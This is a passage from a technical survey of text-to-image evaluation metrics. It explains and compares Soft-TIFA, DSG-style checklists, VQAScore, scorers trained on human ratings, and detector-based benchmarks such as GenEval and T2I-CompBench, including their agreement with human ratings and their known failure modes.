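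The root also means that the geometric mean does not itself estimate the share of images that pass. An image can score 0.62 and still almost certainly contain a fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had an average geometric mean of 44.6%, but people passed only 31.0% of its images, and the metric exceeded the human pass rate for all eight generators in the study. The arithmetic mean came closer to its own target, the share of atoms that are correct. It was 82.8% for Gemini, and people judged 84.4% of the atoms correct.

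The geometric mean is also sensitive to how extreme the judge's probabilities are. In the seven-atom example, lowering the failed atom from 0.05 to the 0.00000005 that the judge gave the cows would reduce the score from 0.62 to 0.09, even though both values amount to a firm "no". Two judges could therefore agree on every answer and still give the same image very different scores, which makes it risky to compare Soft-TIFA scores from different judges.

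For ranking images, the geometric mean did better than the alternatives. Kamath and colleagues compared each metric with people's verdicts on whether an image met its entire prompt, using the VLM Qwen3-VL as the judge throughout:

| Metric | AUROC on GenEval 2 prompts |
|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0% |
| VQAScore | 92.4% |
| TIFA | 91.6% |

With VQAScore, the judge answers one question about the whole prompt. Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore was larger, about five or six points, when the judges were two older Qwen models. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore was slightly ahead, 91.2% to 90.6%.

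These prompts suit Soft-TIFA unusually well. Its templates guarantee a question for every atom, while TIFA's language model may leave some atoms out. Most prompts that people write don't follow a template. When Ramos and colleagues applied Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean to questions that a language model had written for other prompt collections, it no longer consistently beat VQAScore.

The evidence for using probabilities is stronger, because Ramos and colleagues also tested that change alone. When they kept the same questions and judge but switched from hard answers to probabilities, the group score on Winoground, the test with reordered captions, rose from 48.5% to 64.8%.

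### Checklists for long prompts

GenEval 2 prompts have at most ten atoms. Arena-T2I Hard, which Ban and colleagues released in June 2026, extends DSG's approach to far longer prompts. The researchers selected 310 especially long and detailed prompts from those that users had submitted to a public image-comparison site between January and March 2026. The prompts average about 2,500 characters and 31 yes/no questions each, with up to 88 questions for a single prompt. One prompt, which has 74 questions, asks for a portrait of a woman with burgundy hair, two pupils in each eye and a tattoo with specific wording on her right collarbone.

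The language model Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions and lists the dependencies between them. A VLM then answers them based on the image, and any question that depends on a failed one scores zero. The final score is the share of questions answered "yes".

Of eleven commercial systems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored highest, at 0.855, and Ideogram 3 scored lowest, at 0.523. On DSG's own prompts, all eleven scored between 0.84 and 0.95. The longer checklists therefore separate the systems much better, though this is partly because the researchers chose hard prompts. Scores for lettering varied the most, from 0.47 to 0.91, but only 21 prompts were mainly about text.

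These are all atom-level scores. If a system met each of 31 requirements 85.5% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of its images would meet all of them. Real failures cluster, partly because a missing object also causes every question that depends on it to fail, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, the best system probably gets at least one detail wrong in most of these images.

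Ban and colleagues also tested whether the dependency rule matters when the checklist is a training signal. They trained one copy of the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the rule and another without it. A VLM compared their images on 1,000 new prompts, and the copy trained without the rule won 45.8% of the time, modestly below the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

### Questions that never get asked

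A requirement can't affect the score if no question covers it. DSG's questions covered every requirement in the 30 prompts that experts checked, but Ramos and colleagues found gaps when they ran its tuple step on short captions built from templates. The language model produced no tuples for 47% of captions that only described something absent, such as "a kitchen with no people", and for 23% of captions that only described what was present. In the running example, *no spoon* is the atom most likely to be missed. If it were, Image D, which contains a spoon, would get a perfect score of 6/6.

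Language models also differ in how finely they divide a prompt. When Ban and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.4, write checklists for Arena-T2I Hard, it produced about 43 questions per prompt. The paper gives the average for the original checklists as 31 in one place and about 10 in another, so the size of the difference is unclear. Changing the model that writes the checklists hardly affects the overall ranking, but within a single prompt the systems' scores under the two checklists had an average correlation of only 0.67. Checklist scores are therefore much more reliable for comparing systems over hundreds of prompts than for comparing a few images.

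How a model divides the prompt also determines how much each part counts. Every question has equal weight, so an object with a longer description counts for more. In the running example, an image without cups loses four of the seven atoms, while an image without a vase loses three. If a prompt describes a woman's jewellery at length, the jewellery may count for more than what she is doing.

### Context lost in splitting

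Short, simple questions are easier to interpret, but they can lose information about how the parts of a prompt fit together. For "a black dog chasing a brown dog", a strict split produces three questions: is there a black dog, is there a brown dog, and is one dog chasing another? An image of the brown dog chasing the black dog would pass all three. "Is the black dog chasing the brown dog?" would catch the mistake, but it combines colour and action, and DSG tries to avoid such compound questions.

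Ramos and colleagues measured this loss on Winoground. With DSG's tuples, 13% of the caption pairs produced identical question lists, so no judge could score the two captions differently. When the language model skipped the tuples and wrote questions directly from the caption, only 0.5% of the pairs had identical lists, and the group score rose from 44.8% to 65.8%. Much of the loss therefore came from the tuples rather than from using several questions. Asking the same judge one question about the whole caption still did better, at 75.5%.

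The judge for Arena-T2I Hard sees the full prompt alongside the questions. This helps it work out which dog a question refers to. It may also make the judge more likely to answer "yes", since the prompt describes what the image is supposed to show.

### Judge errors that add up

Every extra question gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In 2023, Hu and colleagues compared VQA models with people on 1,029 questions about generated images, and the best model, mPLUG, was right 84.5% of the time. Ban and colleagues' best judge reached 93.0%, but even at that accuracy, a judge would get about two of 31 questions wrong per image. With a dependency graph, a wrong answer can also lose the points for questions that depend on it. If the judge overlooks the cups in image A, the image loses four of its seven points even though it is perfect.

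Averaging over many images reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of consistent bias. PaLI, the model Cho and colleagues used to answer the questions, scored images too high. It gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 an average of 80.5%, while people's answers to the same questions gave 59.1%. PaLI ranked the three generators in the same order as people did, but the gap between the best and the worst was only 3.4 points, compared with 7.1 from people's answers. It was especially poor at reading text, and almost always answered "yes" when an image contained any lettering.

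Newer judges can be lenient too. Ban and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 99% of the requirements that an image met, but only 49% of those it didn't meet. The two stronger judges caught 81% to 85% of the failures. Soft-TIFA scores can also be too low. For verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", Soft-TIFA gave four recent generators an average of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%.

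Judge errors also matter more as image models improve. Hu and colleagues found that judge errors caused fewer than 25% of the wrong answers from mPLUG, and that faults in the images caused the rest. But those images came from early generators that made many mistakes. Suppose a judge detects every real fault but wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that an image meets. About one in ten of the reported faults is false if the generator meets 70% of its requirements, and about half are false if it meets 95%.

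## Scoring the whole prompt at once: VQAScore and scorers trained on human ratings

Splitting a prompt into questions can lose the connections between its parts, as with the black dog chasing the brown one. A whole-prompt score instead comes from asking the judge model one question about the entire prompt. The best-known example is VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*.

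### One question, one probability

VQAScore inserts the prompt into a fixed template: "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the judge gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

For the running example, the question is whether the figure shows "two blue cups to the left of a red vase, with no spoon". Image A does, so a good judge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.92. Image B has red cups and a blue vase, so the judge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.15.

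VQAScore can separate them because the question keeps "blue" next to "cups" and "red" next to "vase", and the judge, unlike CLIP, processes those words together with the image.

Lin and colleagues use Winoground captions to show the problem with splitting a prompt into separate questions. One caption describes someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily. DSG's questions for it include "Is the someone happy?" and "Is there another person?" If an image swaps the two moods, the answer to both is still "yes". VQAScore's single question includes which person is happy and which is angry.

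VQAScore is also fast, because it doesn't need a language model to write questions first. Ramos and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds per image for VQAScore and 0.36 for Soft-TIFA, using the same judge and hardware.

### The CLIP-FlanT5 judge

Any VLM that exposes its answer probabilities can serve as the judge. Lin and colleagues tried existing open models, then trained their own, CLIP-FlanT5, to fix what they saw as a weakness in those models.

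LLaVA-1.5, a popular open VLM at the time, passes the image to its language model before the question. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the question can't affect how the model represents the image. CLIP-FlanT5 instead uses FlanT5, whose encoder lets every token draw on every other, so a question about blue cups can change how the model represents the part of the image that shows the cups.

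Lin and colleagues otherwise followed LLaVA-1.5's training procedure. They kept CLIP's image encoder frozen and used 558,000 captioned images to train a small network connecting it to FlanT5. They then trained that network and FlanT5 together on a mixture of 665,000 question-answering examples.

VQAScore with this judge had a group score of 46.0% on Winoground, far below the human score. CLIPScore had 7.8% with the same image encoder, so the encoder's output must contain much of the information that CLIPScore misses, as the probes by Koishigarina and colleagues also suggested. The comparison isn't exact, because CLIP-FlanT5 receives many vectors per image and CLIPScore uses only one.

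The evidence for letting the question affect how the model processes the image is less clear. FlanT5 with 11 billion parameters scored 46.0%, compared with 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5's 13-billion-parameter language model, and even a 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 scored 34.8%. But FlanT5 had already been trained on more than 400 language datasets, many with difficult questions, which may explain part of its lead. The question-answering examples clearly mattered, since CLIP-FlanT5 scored only 11.0% when its training stopped after the captions.

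### What the ablations showed

VQAScore differs from DSG in two ways: it asks one question instead of several, and it uses a probability instead of a yes/no answer. Lin and colleagues tested each change separately on Winoground, with CLIP-FlanT5 as the judge throughout:

| Questions | Yes/no answers | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Several, written by DSG | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| One, about the whole prompt | 15.3% | 46.0% |

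Both changes helped, and using probabilities helped more. One reason is that many judges answer "yes" too often. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of DSG's Winoground questions whose correct answer was "no". Such a judge might answer "yes" for both A and B, which ties them, but assign "yes" a probability of 0.95 for A and 0.70 for B, which ranks them correctly.

Winoground also penalises ties heavily. With one yes/no question per caption, an item passes only if the judge's answer is "yes" for both correct pairings of image and caption and "no" for both wrong ones. Random yes/no answers would pass one time in 16, or about 6%, so the 15.3% is better than guessing, though it is below the 16.7% that random graded scores would get.

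The disadvantage of splitting the prompt into questions also depends on the judge and on how well the questions are written, and it was smaller in the later tests by Ramos and colleagues.

VQAScore's results also depend somewhat on its template. Across 16 wordings of the question, CLIP-FlanT5's group score ranged from 40.8% to 46.5%, and LLaVA-1.5's ranged from 18.2% to 35.0%. Changing the answer had a larger effect on CLIP-FlanT5, whose group score fell to 18.0% when the template asked for "correct" or "wrong" and VQAScore was the probability of "Correct".

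### What the number leaves out

A low VQAScore does not show which requirement the image failed. If image B scores 0.15, the cause could be wrong colours, an extra cup or a spoon. Developers who want to know whether their model has trouble with counting or with colours need a separate question about each requirement, or prompts that each test one skill.

The score is also easy to mistake for the chance that the image is correct. It can be read that way only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of images with a score of 0.8 match their prompts, and the method doesn't ensure this.

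Results from Lin and colleagues show how large the error can be. They built GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts written with professional designers, and had people rate images for 527 of them from 1 to 5, where 5 means an exact match. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average rating of 3.1 on the simpler prompts, so at most about 54% of its ratings can have been 5s, even if all the rest were 1s. Its average VQAScore was 0.78.

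Tests on other tasks also suggest that VLMs' probabilities can be unreliable. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) measured the calibration of Qwen3-VL-8B on yes/no questions about dialogues involving maps. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.09 when the right answer was "yes" and 0.40 when it was "no". If image scoring is similar, the probabilities will be least reliable for images that don't match their prompts. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 visual questions but answered only 55.6% correctly, though the method of calculating confidence may have inflated it.

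A poorly calibrated metric can still rank images well. DALL-E 3, which people rated 4.3 on the same simpler prompts, also had a higher VQAScore, at 0.90. Poor calibration is a problem when someone sets a pass mark, such as 0.5, or compares scores from two different judges.

### Scorers trained on general preference

Another approach is to train a model on human judgements of images. The result depends on what the people were asked.

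*ImageReward* (2023) describes a scorer trained on 136,892 comparisons between images for 8,878 real users' prompts. Annotators first rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images by preference. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on web users' choices between two images.

Both scorers mix appeal with faithfulness, much as leaderboard votes do. If people choose a beautifully lit B over a dull A even though B's colours are swapped, the scorer learns to rank B higher. That helps predict which picture users will like, but it makes the score a worse measure of faithfulness.

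Comparisons also don't give the scorer a fixed scale. They show which of two images for the same prompt should score higher, but not whether either matches the prompt well, so a pair of good images can provide the same training signal as a pair of bad ones.

Preference training doesn't seem to fix CLIP's trouble with word order either. On Winoground, Lin and colleagues measured group scores of 6.8% for PickScore and 12.8% for ImageReward, both below chance. They suggest that the underlying models limit the scorers and that the training prompts may contain too few complex descriptions.

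### EvalMuse-40K and FGA-BLIP2

A scorer can instead learn from human ratings of faithfulness. For *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues collected such ratings for 40,000 images from 20 image models. Half of the 4,000 prompts came from real users, and GPT-4 wrote the other half to test particular skills, such as counting and rendering text.

GPT-4 also split each prompt into elements, which are much like atoms. Annotators rated the whole image from 1 to 5 for alignment and marked each element as present or not. They recorded malformed faces, hands and objects separately, which should help keep image quality out of the alignment ratings. They could also flag a prompt that was badly split or made no sense. Three people rated each image. If their overall ratings differed by two points or more, the researchers collected more, up to six in total. The final score is the average rating.

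Han and colleagues used three quarters of this data to train FGA-BLIP2, a scorer with about one billion parameters based on an older vision-language model, BLIP-2. It combines the prompt's tokens with learned query vectors, then lets both draw information from the image. The averaged output for the queries gives the overall score, and the output at each word's position gives that word's score. A separate part of the model predicts which words matter, so that words like "the" don't count. The model therefore produces the overall score and a score for each element in one pass.

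Training minimises this loss:

Loss = e^σ × (overall error + element error + 0.1 × word-selection error)

Each error is the absolute difference between the model's output and the human label. The σ in the weight is the variance of people's overall scores across the images for one prompt. The weight is 1 when all the images have the same score (σ = 0) and about 2.7 when σ is 1. The weighting is meant to focus training on prompts where some images succeed and others fail. Prompts whose images all score alike could teach the model to judge how hard the prompt is without looking closely at the image.

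On TIFA160, a set of 800 images, the weighting raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings only from 0.751 to 0.754. Selecting the relevant words helped much more, raising the correlation of the averaged element scores from 0.630 to 0.717.

Unlike VQAScore, FGA-BLIP2 can show which parts of a prompt failed, but its element scores are only moderately reliable. They matched people's verdicts on 77% of the elements in the test set, compared with 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no training on these ratings. At 77%, a prompt with seven elements would get between one and two wrong verdicts per image on average.

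### DynEval: learning from a larger model

Human ratings are expensive, so *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer without them. The researchers generated 500,000 images from user prompts with 36 image models, giving the harder prompts to the stronger models. A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote questions about each image and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 250,000 examples whose scores were relatively low for their group of image models, then trained Qwen3-VL models with two and four billion parameters to reproduce the questions and scores.

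DynEval learns to reproduce the larger model's judgments of images, including any consistent mistakes. It also measures more than faithfulness to the prompt. Half of the combined score used to select the training examples measured image quality, and even the alignment half included questions about distortions such as fused or floating objects. An image of a toothbrush hovering above a bus could therefore lose points even if the prompt asked for it.

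### Train a scorer or replace the judge?

The argument for training on people's ratings is that they contain information a general-purpose VLM lacks. Some of that information is useful on other image sets too. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter VLM InternVL2.5 on EvalMuse-40K, its scores followed people's ratings more closely on all four other image sets they tried.

A trained scorer may work well only on images and prompts like those it learned from. FGA-BLIP2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on EvalMuse-40K's own test set, compared with 0.49 for VQAScore. On images that four newer generators made for GenEval 2 prompts, Marjit and colleagues found the reverse, 0.39 for FGA-BLIP2 and 0.62 for VQAScore. Only one person rated each of those images, and both the prompts and the generators were new, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop.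 VQAScore has a related problem. Kamath and colleagues found that it tends to drift from human judgement on images made after the release of the model it uses as a judge.

However, VQAScore's judge is much easier to replace. Ramos and colleagues swapped CLIP-FlanT5 for Qwen3-VL-4B and changed nothing else. The Spearman correlation with human ratings rose by 0.075 on GenAI-Bench and by 0.124 on RichHF-18K, but fell from 0.695 to 0.658 on TIFA160.

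The four-billion-parameter DynEval starts from the same Qwen3-VL-4B, so we can compare training the model with simply asking it the question. VQAScore agreed with people better than DynEval did on GenAI-Bench (0.628 vs. 0.595) and RichHF-18K (0.607 vs. 0.546), but DynEval was far ahead on TIFA160, at 0.802. Asking several questions doesn't by itself explain that lead, because Soft-TIFA with the same judge reached only 0.667. Training can therefore improve agreement a lot on some collections, but it doesn't help on all of them.

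Researchers can also use the same ratings to train a newer model, as Han and colleagues did with several VLMs. This takes more work than swapping the judge, but the ratings can remain useful after any one scorer becomes outdated.

A newer judge is not always better. With VQAScore on GenAI-Bench, Ramos and colleagues measured correlations of 0.698 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.723 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.659 for Qwen3.8-27B, the newest of the three. Researchers therefore need to check a new judge against human ratings before adopting it, and to rescore their older images with it.

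## Fixed checks with object detectors: GenEval and T2I-CompBench

In a detector-based check, an object detector finds the objects in an image and outputs a box for each, with a label such as "cup" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Fixed rules then count the boxes or compare their positions to decide whether the image meets a requirement. In question-based metrics and whole-prompt scores, a judge model makes that decision. GenEval and T2I-CompBench, both from 2023, are widely used detector-based benchmarks, although T2I-CompBench uses detection for only some skills.

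### GenEval's prompts and rules

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote six sentence templates and filled them at random from short lists, which gave 553 prompts:

| Category | Prompts | A prompt of this form |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a cup |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a cup and a vase |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of two cups |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a blue cup |
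| Position | 100 | a photo of a cup left of a vase |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a blue cup and a red vase |

The objects are the 80 categories of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that most leading detectors learn from. Counts run from two to four, and the positions are left, right, above and below. There are ten colours, excluding grey because grey objects often look nearly black or white.

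The check has up to four steps, depending on the category:

1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, finds the objects and outlines each one with a mask. GenEval keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3. If a requested object is missing, the image fails.
2. For counting prompts, the number of detections must match the prompt exactly. The confidence threshold rises to 0.9 here, because the detector tends to produce extra low-confidence boxes when an image shows several objects of the same type.
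3. For colours, GenEval crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the mask grey. CLIP then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a blue cup" for all ten colours, and the closest match is the object's colour.
4. For positions, GenEval compares the centres of the two boxes.

Object B is to the right of object A if:

x_B > x_A + 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

Here x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is its width. The vertical rule is the same but uses vertical positions and heights. If a cup is 100 pixels wide and a vase is 120, the vase counts as right of the cup only if its centre is more than 22 pixels to the right of the cup's centre. Ghosh and colleagues added this margin because people don't see merged or heavily overlapping objects as being to the left or right of each other.

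CLIP is bad at matching colours to objects, but it can still check colours here because the crop contains only one object. On attribute-binding prompts, Cohen's kappa between GenEval and human judgements was 0.01 when CLIP classified the whole image, and 0.49 when it classified the crop with the grey background.

An image passes only if it satisfies every rule for its category. GenEval computes the pass rate for each of its six categories, using four images per prompt, and averages the six rates. This score is a form of prompt-level accuracy, but GenEval's prompts contain very few atoms, so it isn't comparable with prompt-level accuracy on long prompts.

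Ghosh and colleagues' code also records why each image failed, for example "expected handbag≥4, found 2". *LEDGE* (2026) converts these reasons into instructions for an image-editing model, such as to recolour an object or remove an extra one, but the instructions are wrong when the detector makes a mistake.

### GenEval's rules on the running example

No GenEval prompt combines a count, two colours and a position, so "two blue cups to the left of a red vase, with no spoon" could not appear in the benchmark. A researcher could still apply the rules one at a time:

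| Image | What it shows | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two blue cups to the left of a red vase | Pass | |
| B | Two red cups to the left of a blue vase | Fail | Wrong colours |
| C | Three blue cups to the left of a red vase | Fail | Expected two cups, found three |
| D | The same as A, plus a spoon | Pass | |

Image D passes because no GenEval category checks that an object is absent. The detector itself could find the spoon, since spoons are a COCO category. The position rule compares one object with one other, so it doesn't settle whether an image passes when one cup is to the left of the vase and the other is to the right.

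Image C fails only because the prompt specifies a number. Outside the counting category, GenEval sets no upper limit on the number of objects. An image of three books and two laptops passes when the prompt is "a photo of a book and a laptop", and C would pass if the prompt were "a photo of a blue cup and a red vase".

### Agreement with people at release

Ghosh and colleagues collected 1,200 images for 100 of the prompts, in equal numbers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator IF-XL, and web images retrieved with CLIP. Five people described each image and rated how well it fitted the prompt. GenEval's results matched people's judgments 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between pairs of people. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

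For comparison, the researchers turned CLIPScore into a pass/fail test, using the best of four versions of CLIP and the best pass mark for each category:

| Category | GenEval and people | CLIPScore and people | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Two objects | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Colours | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
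| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Attribute binding | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Overall | 83.4% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

GenEval's overall lead over CLIPScore is under four points and comes from counting, position and attribute binding. Even on attribute binding, the lead nearly disappears after correction for chance, with a kappa of 0.49 for GenEval and 0.47 for CLIPScore. The 95% for single objects is not very informative because nearly all of those images were correct, and GenEval's kappa was about zero.

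Ghosh and colleagues chose the 0.9 confidence threshold and the 0.1 position margin because these values gave the best agreement with these same ratings. This could have inflated the results, but agreement was still about 82% in both categories when the researchers chose the settings on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

GenEval gave lower scores than human raters did: 0.50 versus 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.61 versus 0.72 for IF-XL, and 0.35 versus 0.42 for the retrieved images. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably images that people accepted and GenEval rejected. The gap is wider for newer generators, up to 17.7 points in the 2025 audit by Kamath and colleagues.

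### T2I-CompBench: different tools for different skills

The original T2I-CompBench had 6,000 prompts in six categories: colour, shape, texture, spatial relations, actions and complex prompts (*A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, 2023). *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) added counting and 3D relations, bringing the total to 8,000 prompts. Each of the eight categories has 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing. The prompts came from templates, ChatGPT and older collections, and they use 2,470 different nouns.

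The table gives the main tool for each category and its Spearman correlation with human ratings. The last column gives the correlation for GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI that scored images directly.

| Category | Example | Tool | Tool | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | a green bench and a red car | Questions to BLIP | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Shape | a rectangular clock and a long bench | Questions to BLIP | 0.38 | 0.34 |
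| Texture | a rubber ball and a plastic bottle | Questions to BLIP | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2D relations | a girl on the left of a horse | Detector | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 3D relations | a girl in front of a horse | Detector and depth | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Counting | four swans and two suitcases | Detector | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Actions | Prompts with verbs such as "hold" | CLIPScore | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Complex | a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains | Average of three tools | 0.39 | 0.59 |

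**Attributes.** BLIP, a small vision-language model, answers one question per object, such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and the score is the product of the "yes" probabilities. In the running example, image A might get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and image B 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With separate questions, the correlation for colours was 0.80, compared with 0.62 when BLIP answered a single question about the whole prompt. Lin and colleagues found that a single question worked better with VQAScore, but they used a stronger judge, and their Winoground captions are harder to split than a list of coloured objects.

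**2D relations.** A detector called UniDet draws a box around each object. The first object counts as left of the second if its centre is further left, the horizontal distance between the centres is greater than the vertical distance, and the boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) below 0.1. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For "next to" and "near", the centres must be within a maximum distance of each other.

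**3D relations.** A second model estimates how far each part of the image is from the camera. One object is in front of another if it is closer on average and the IoU of their boxes is above 0.5. A cup directly in front of a large vase would fail this check if the vase's box were six times the size of the cup's, because the IoU would be at most 0.17.

**Counting.** If a prompt names n types of object, an image earns 1/(2n) for each type that is present and another 1/(2n) for each correct count. For "two cups and a vase", image C has both types but the wrong number of cups, so it scores 0.75. GenEval gives no partial credit, so a single wrong count means a score of zero.

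The "3-in-1" score for complex prompts is the average of CLIPScore, the BLIP score and the UniDet score. Across six generators, the average CLIP cosine on these prompts ranged only from 0.29 to 0.31, so CLIPScore adds nearly the same amount to every generator's score and hardly affects the ranking.

Huang and colleagues used several tools because no single one worked well for everything. The VLMs of the time often miscounted and confused left with right. Bounding boxes can help with both problems, but they contain no information about texture or about who is holding what. The correlations support this choice for 2023. The specialised tools beat GPT-4V in six categories, while GPT-4V did better on actions and complex prompts, where no simple rule applies. However, GPT-4V's ratings covered only a fifth of the images, and some of the differences are small. VLMs are now far better, so the comparison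 is little help in choosing a tool for a new benchmark.

### Where the rules fail

**Objects under other objects.** Kamath and colleagues expect GenEval to reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table because the boxes overlap so much. A detector's box for a table usually includes the legs and the space between them, so the suitcase is inside it. Suppose the table's box is 300 pixels high, and the suitcase is 220 pixels high and stands level with the table's feet. The centres are then 40 pixels apart vertically, which is less than GenEval's margin of 0.1 × (300 + 220), or 52 pixels, so the correct image fails. By the published formula, a suitcase in this position passes only if it is less than two thirds of the table's height.

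T2I-CompBench's 2D rule is stricter. A suitcase 150 pixels wide and 150 high passes GenEval's check but fails this one, because its IoU with the table is 0.19 and the limit is 0.1. The suitcase would pass only if its box had less than a tenth of the area of the table's box.

The detector's mask often includes the gaps in an object, and the background showing through them can cause CLIP to misclassify the object's color. For example, it might classify a white bicycle in front of a green hedge as green.

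**Overlapping objects of one type.** The detector may draw one box around two cups when one partly hides the other, which makes the count too low. The opposite mistake, two boxes on one object, seems rare at the 0.9 threshold. *LEDGE* checked GenEval's failures for heavily overlapping boxes that could explain an excess count, and found three such cases among 3,802 failures.

**Missing categories and unfamiliar styles.** A detector trained on COCO can count people but not their fingers. It also does worse on clip art because it learned mainly from photographs. UniDet learned from four collections, including COCO, so it recognises more kinds of object. But in *TIIF-Bench*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that UniDet often misses objects in the complex scenes that current generators produce. A missed object lowers the score even when the image matches the prompt.

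**Unclear prompts.** The uncheckable prompt about an aged wine comes from T2I-CompBench and was written by a language model. Other prompts in the benchmark are vague. Its shape category includes words such as "big", "tall" and "short", which mean little without something to compare the object with. This may be partly why nearly every tool's scores agreed less with human judgements on shape than on colour. GenEval's templates avoid this problem, but they produce prompts that few users would write.

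**Near-duplicate prompts.** Wu and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of T2I-CompBench's 8,000 prompts are unique after deduplication, so the benchmark may test far fewer than 8,000 distinct things. Wei and colleagues make a similar criticism and note that the 2,000 prompts for 2D and 3D relations are all between five and eight words long.

The 30% figure may be too low, however. Wei and colleagues measured redundancy by treating prompts as duplicates when their CLIP text vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.85. CLIP is not very sensitive to word order, and Huang and colleagues deliberately included pairs of prompts that differ only in which noun comes first, such as a girl to the left of a horse and a horse to the left of a girl. CLIP probably gives both prompts nearly the same vector, but they require different images, and a generator that ignores word order can get both right only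 by chance. If Wu and colleagues calculated their figure in a similar way, they counted some of the benchmark's most useful prompts as repeats.

### Fixed rules or a VLM judge?

Fixed rules always give the same result for the same image, but GPT-4V's scores varied. When Huang and colleagues had it score 50 images five times each, on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of an image's five scores averaged about seven points. Averages over many images were much more stable.

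Results from fixed rules are also fairly easy to reproduce. In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) reran GenEval on three generators with the official code and got 0.939, 0.746 and 0.665, compared with published scores of 0.93, 0.77 and 0.658. Random starting noise alone moves a GenEval score by 0.01 to 0.02, so a 0.01 difference between two generators isn't meaningful.

VLM judges handle unusual viewpoints, rare objects and free-form prompts better, but their answers depend on the wording of the question. Wei and colleagues warn against including the full prompt in the question, because the VLM may then report things that are in the prompt but not in the image. A VLM may also detect a mistake but not score it sensibly. In one of their examples, the prompt specified eight bottles, and GPT-4o counted ten but still gave the image 85 out of 100. Under T2I-CompBench's counting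 rule, the same image would get half marks.

The rules' mistakes are more predictable, but they don't cancel out over many images. A rule that rejects suitcases under tables does so for every generator, which penalises the ones that draw them correctly. *EPIC* (2026) used the VLM GPT-5.5 to review 227 images that GenEval had rejected, and GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them (84%) as matching their prompts. GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and the review covered no images that GenEval had passed, but 84% is too large a share for the VLM's errors alone to explain. Part of the problem comes from old components rather than from the use of fixed rules. *NegT2IBench* (2026) keeps the rules but uses newer detectors.

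Predictable checks that take little compute are also easy to optimise for. Xu and colleagues had a small VLM inspect each image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and gave the generator up to four attempts. This raised its GenEval score from 0.678 to 0.799, with an average of 2.1 images generated for each final image. The gain depends on the ratio between the rates at which the VLM accepts correct and wrong images. With unlimited retries, the odds that the final image is correct equal the original odds multiplied by that ratio. If 70% of images are correct and the VLM accepts correct ones four times as often as wrong ones, the odds rise from 2.3 to 9.3, so 90% of final images are correct. GenEval scores are therefore comparable only between systems with the same number of attempts.

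Training has a larger effect. Flow-GRPO, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with a reward similar to GenEval's score, reaches 0.939 on GenEval without retries. Some of this improvement carries over to T2I-CompBench++, where its score rose from 0.290 to 0.533 for 2D relations but only from 0.381 to 0.384 for complex prompts. A high GenEval score can thus reflect real progress on simple layouts but little on complex prompts.

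### SANEval: detection without a fixed vocabulary

Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, tried to keep bounding boxes without limiting which objects a benchmark can include. Their detector, YOLO-E, accepts any object name as a query. The benchmark has about 5,000 template prompts and 250 human-written ones, covering colour, shape, texture, spatial relations and counting.

A language model first extracts the objects, attributes, counts and relations from the prompt. It then adds synonyms and broader terms for each object, such as "seabird" and "large bird" for "albatross", and YOLO-E searches for both the original and added terms. The language model then matches YOLO-E's labels to the objects in the prompt. This method finds more objects, but it can also accept the wrong ones, since a gull labelled "bird" could count as an albatross.

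Three scorers use the resulting boxes:

- The attribute scorer crops each object and has a VLM answer an open question, such as "What color is the dress?", which doesn't reveal the expected answer. A language model then rates how close the answer is to the prompt, so turquoise gets partial credit for blue.
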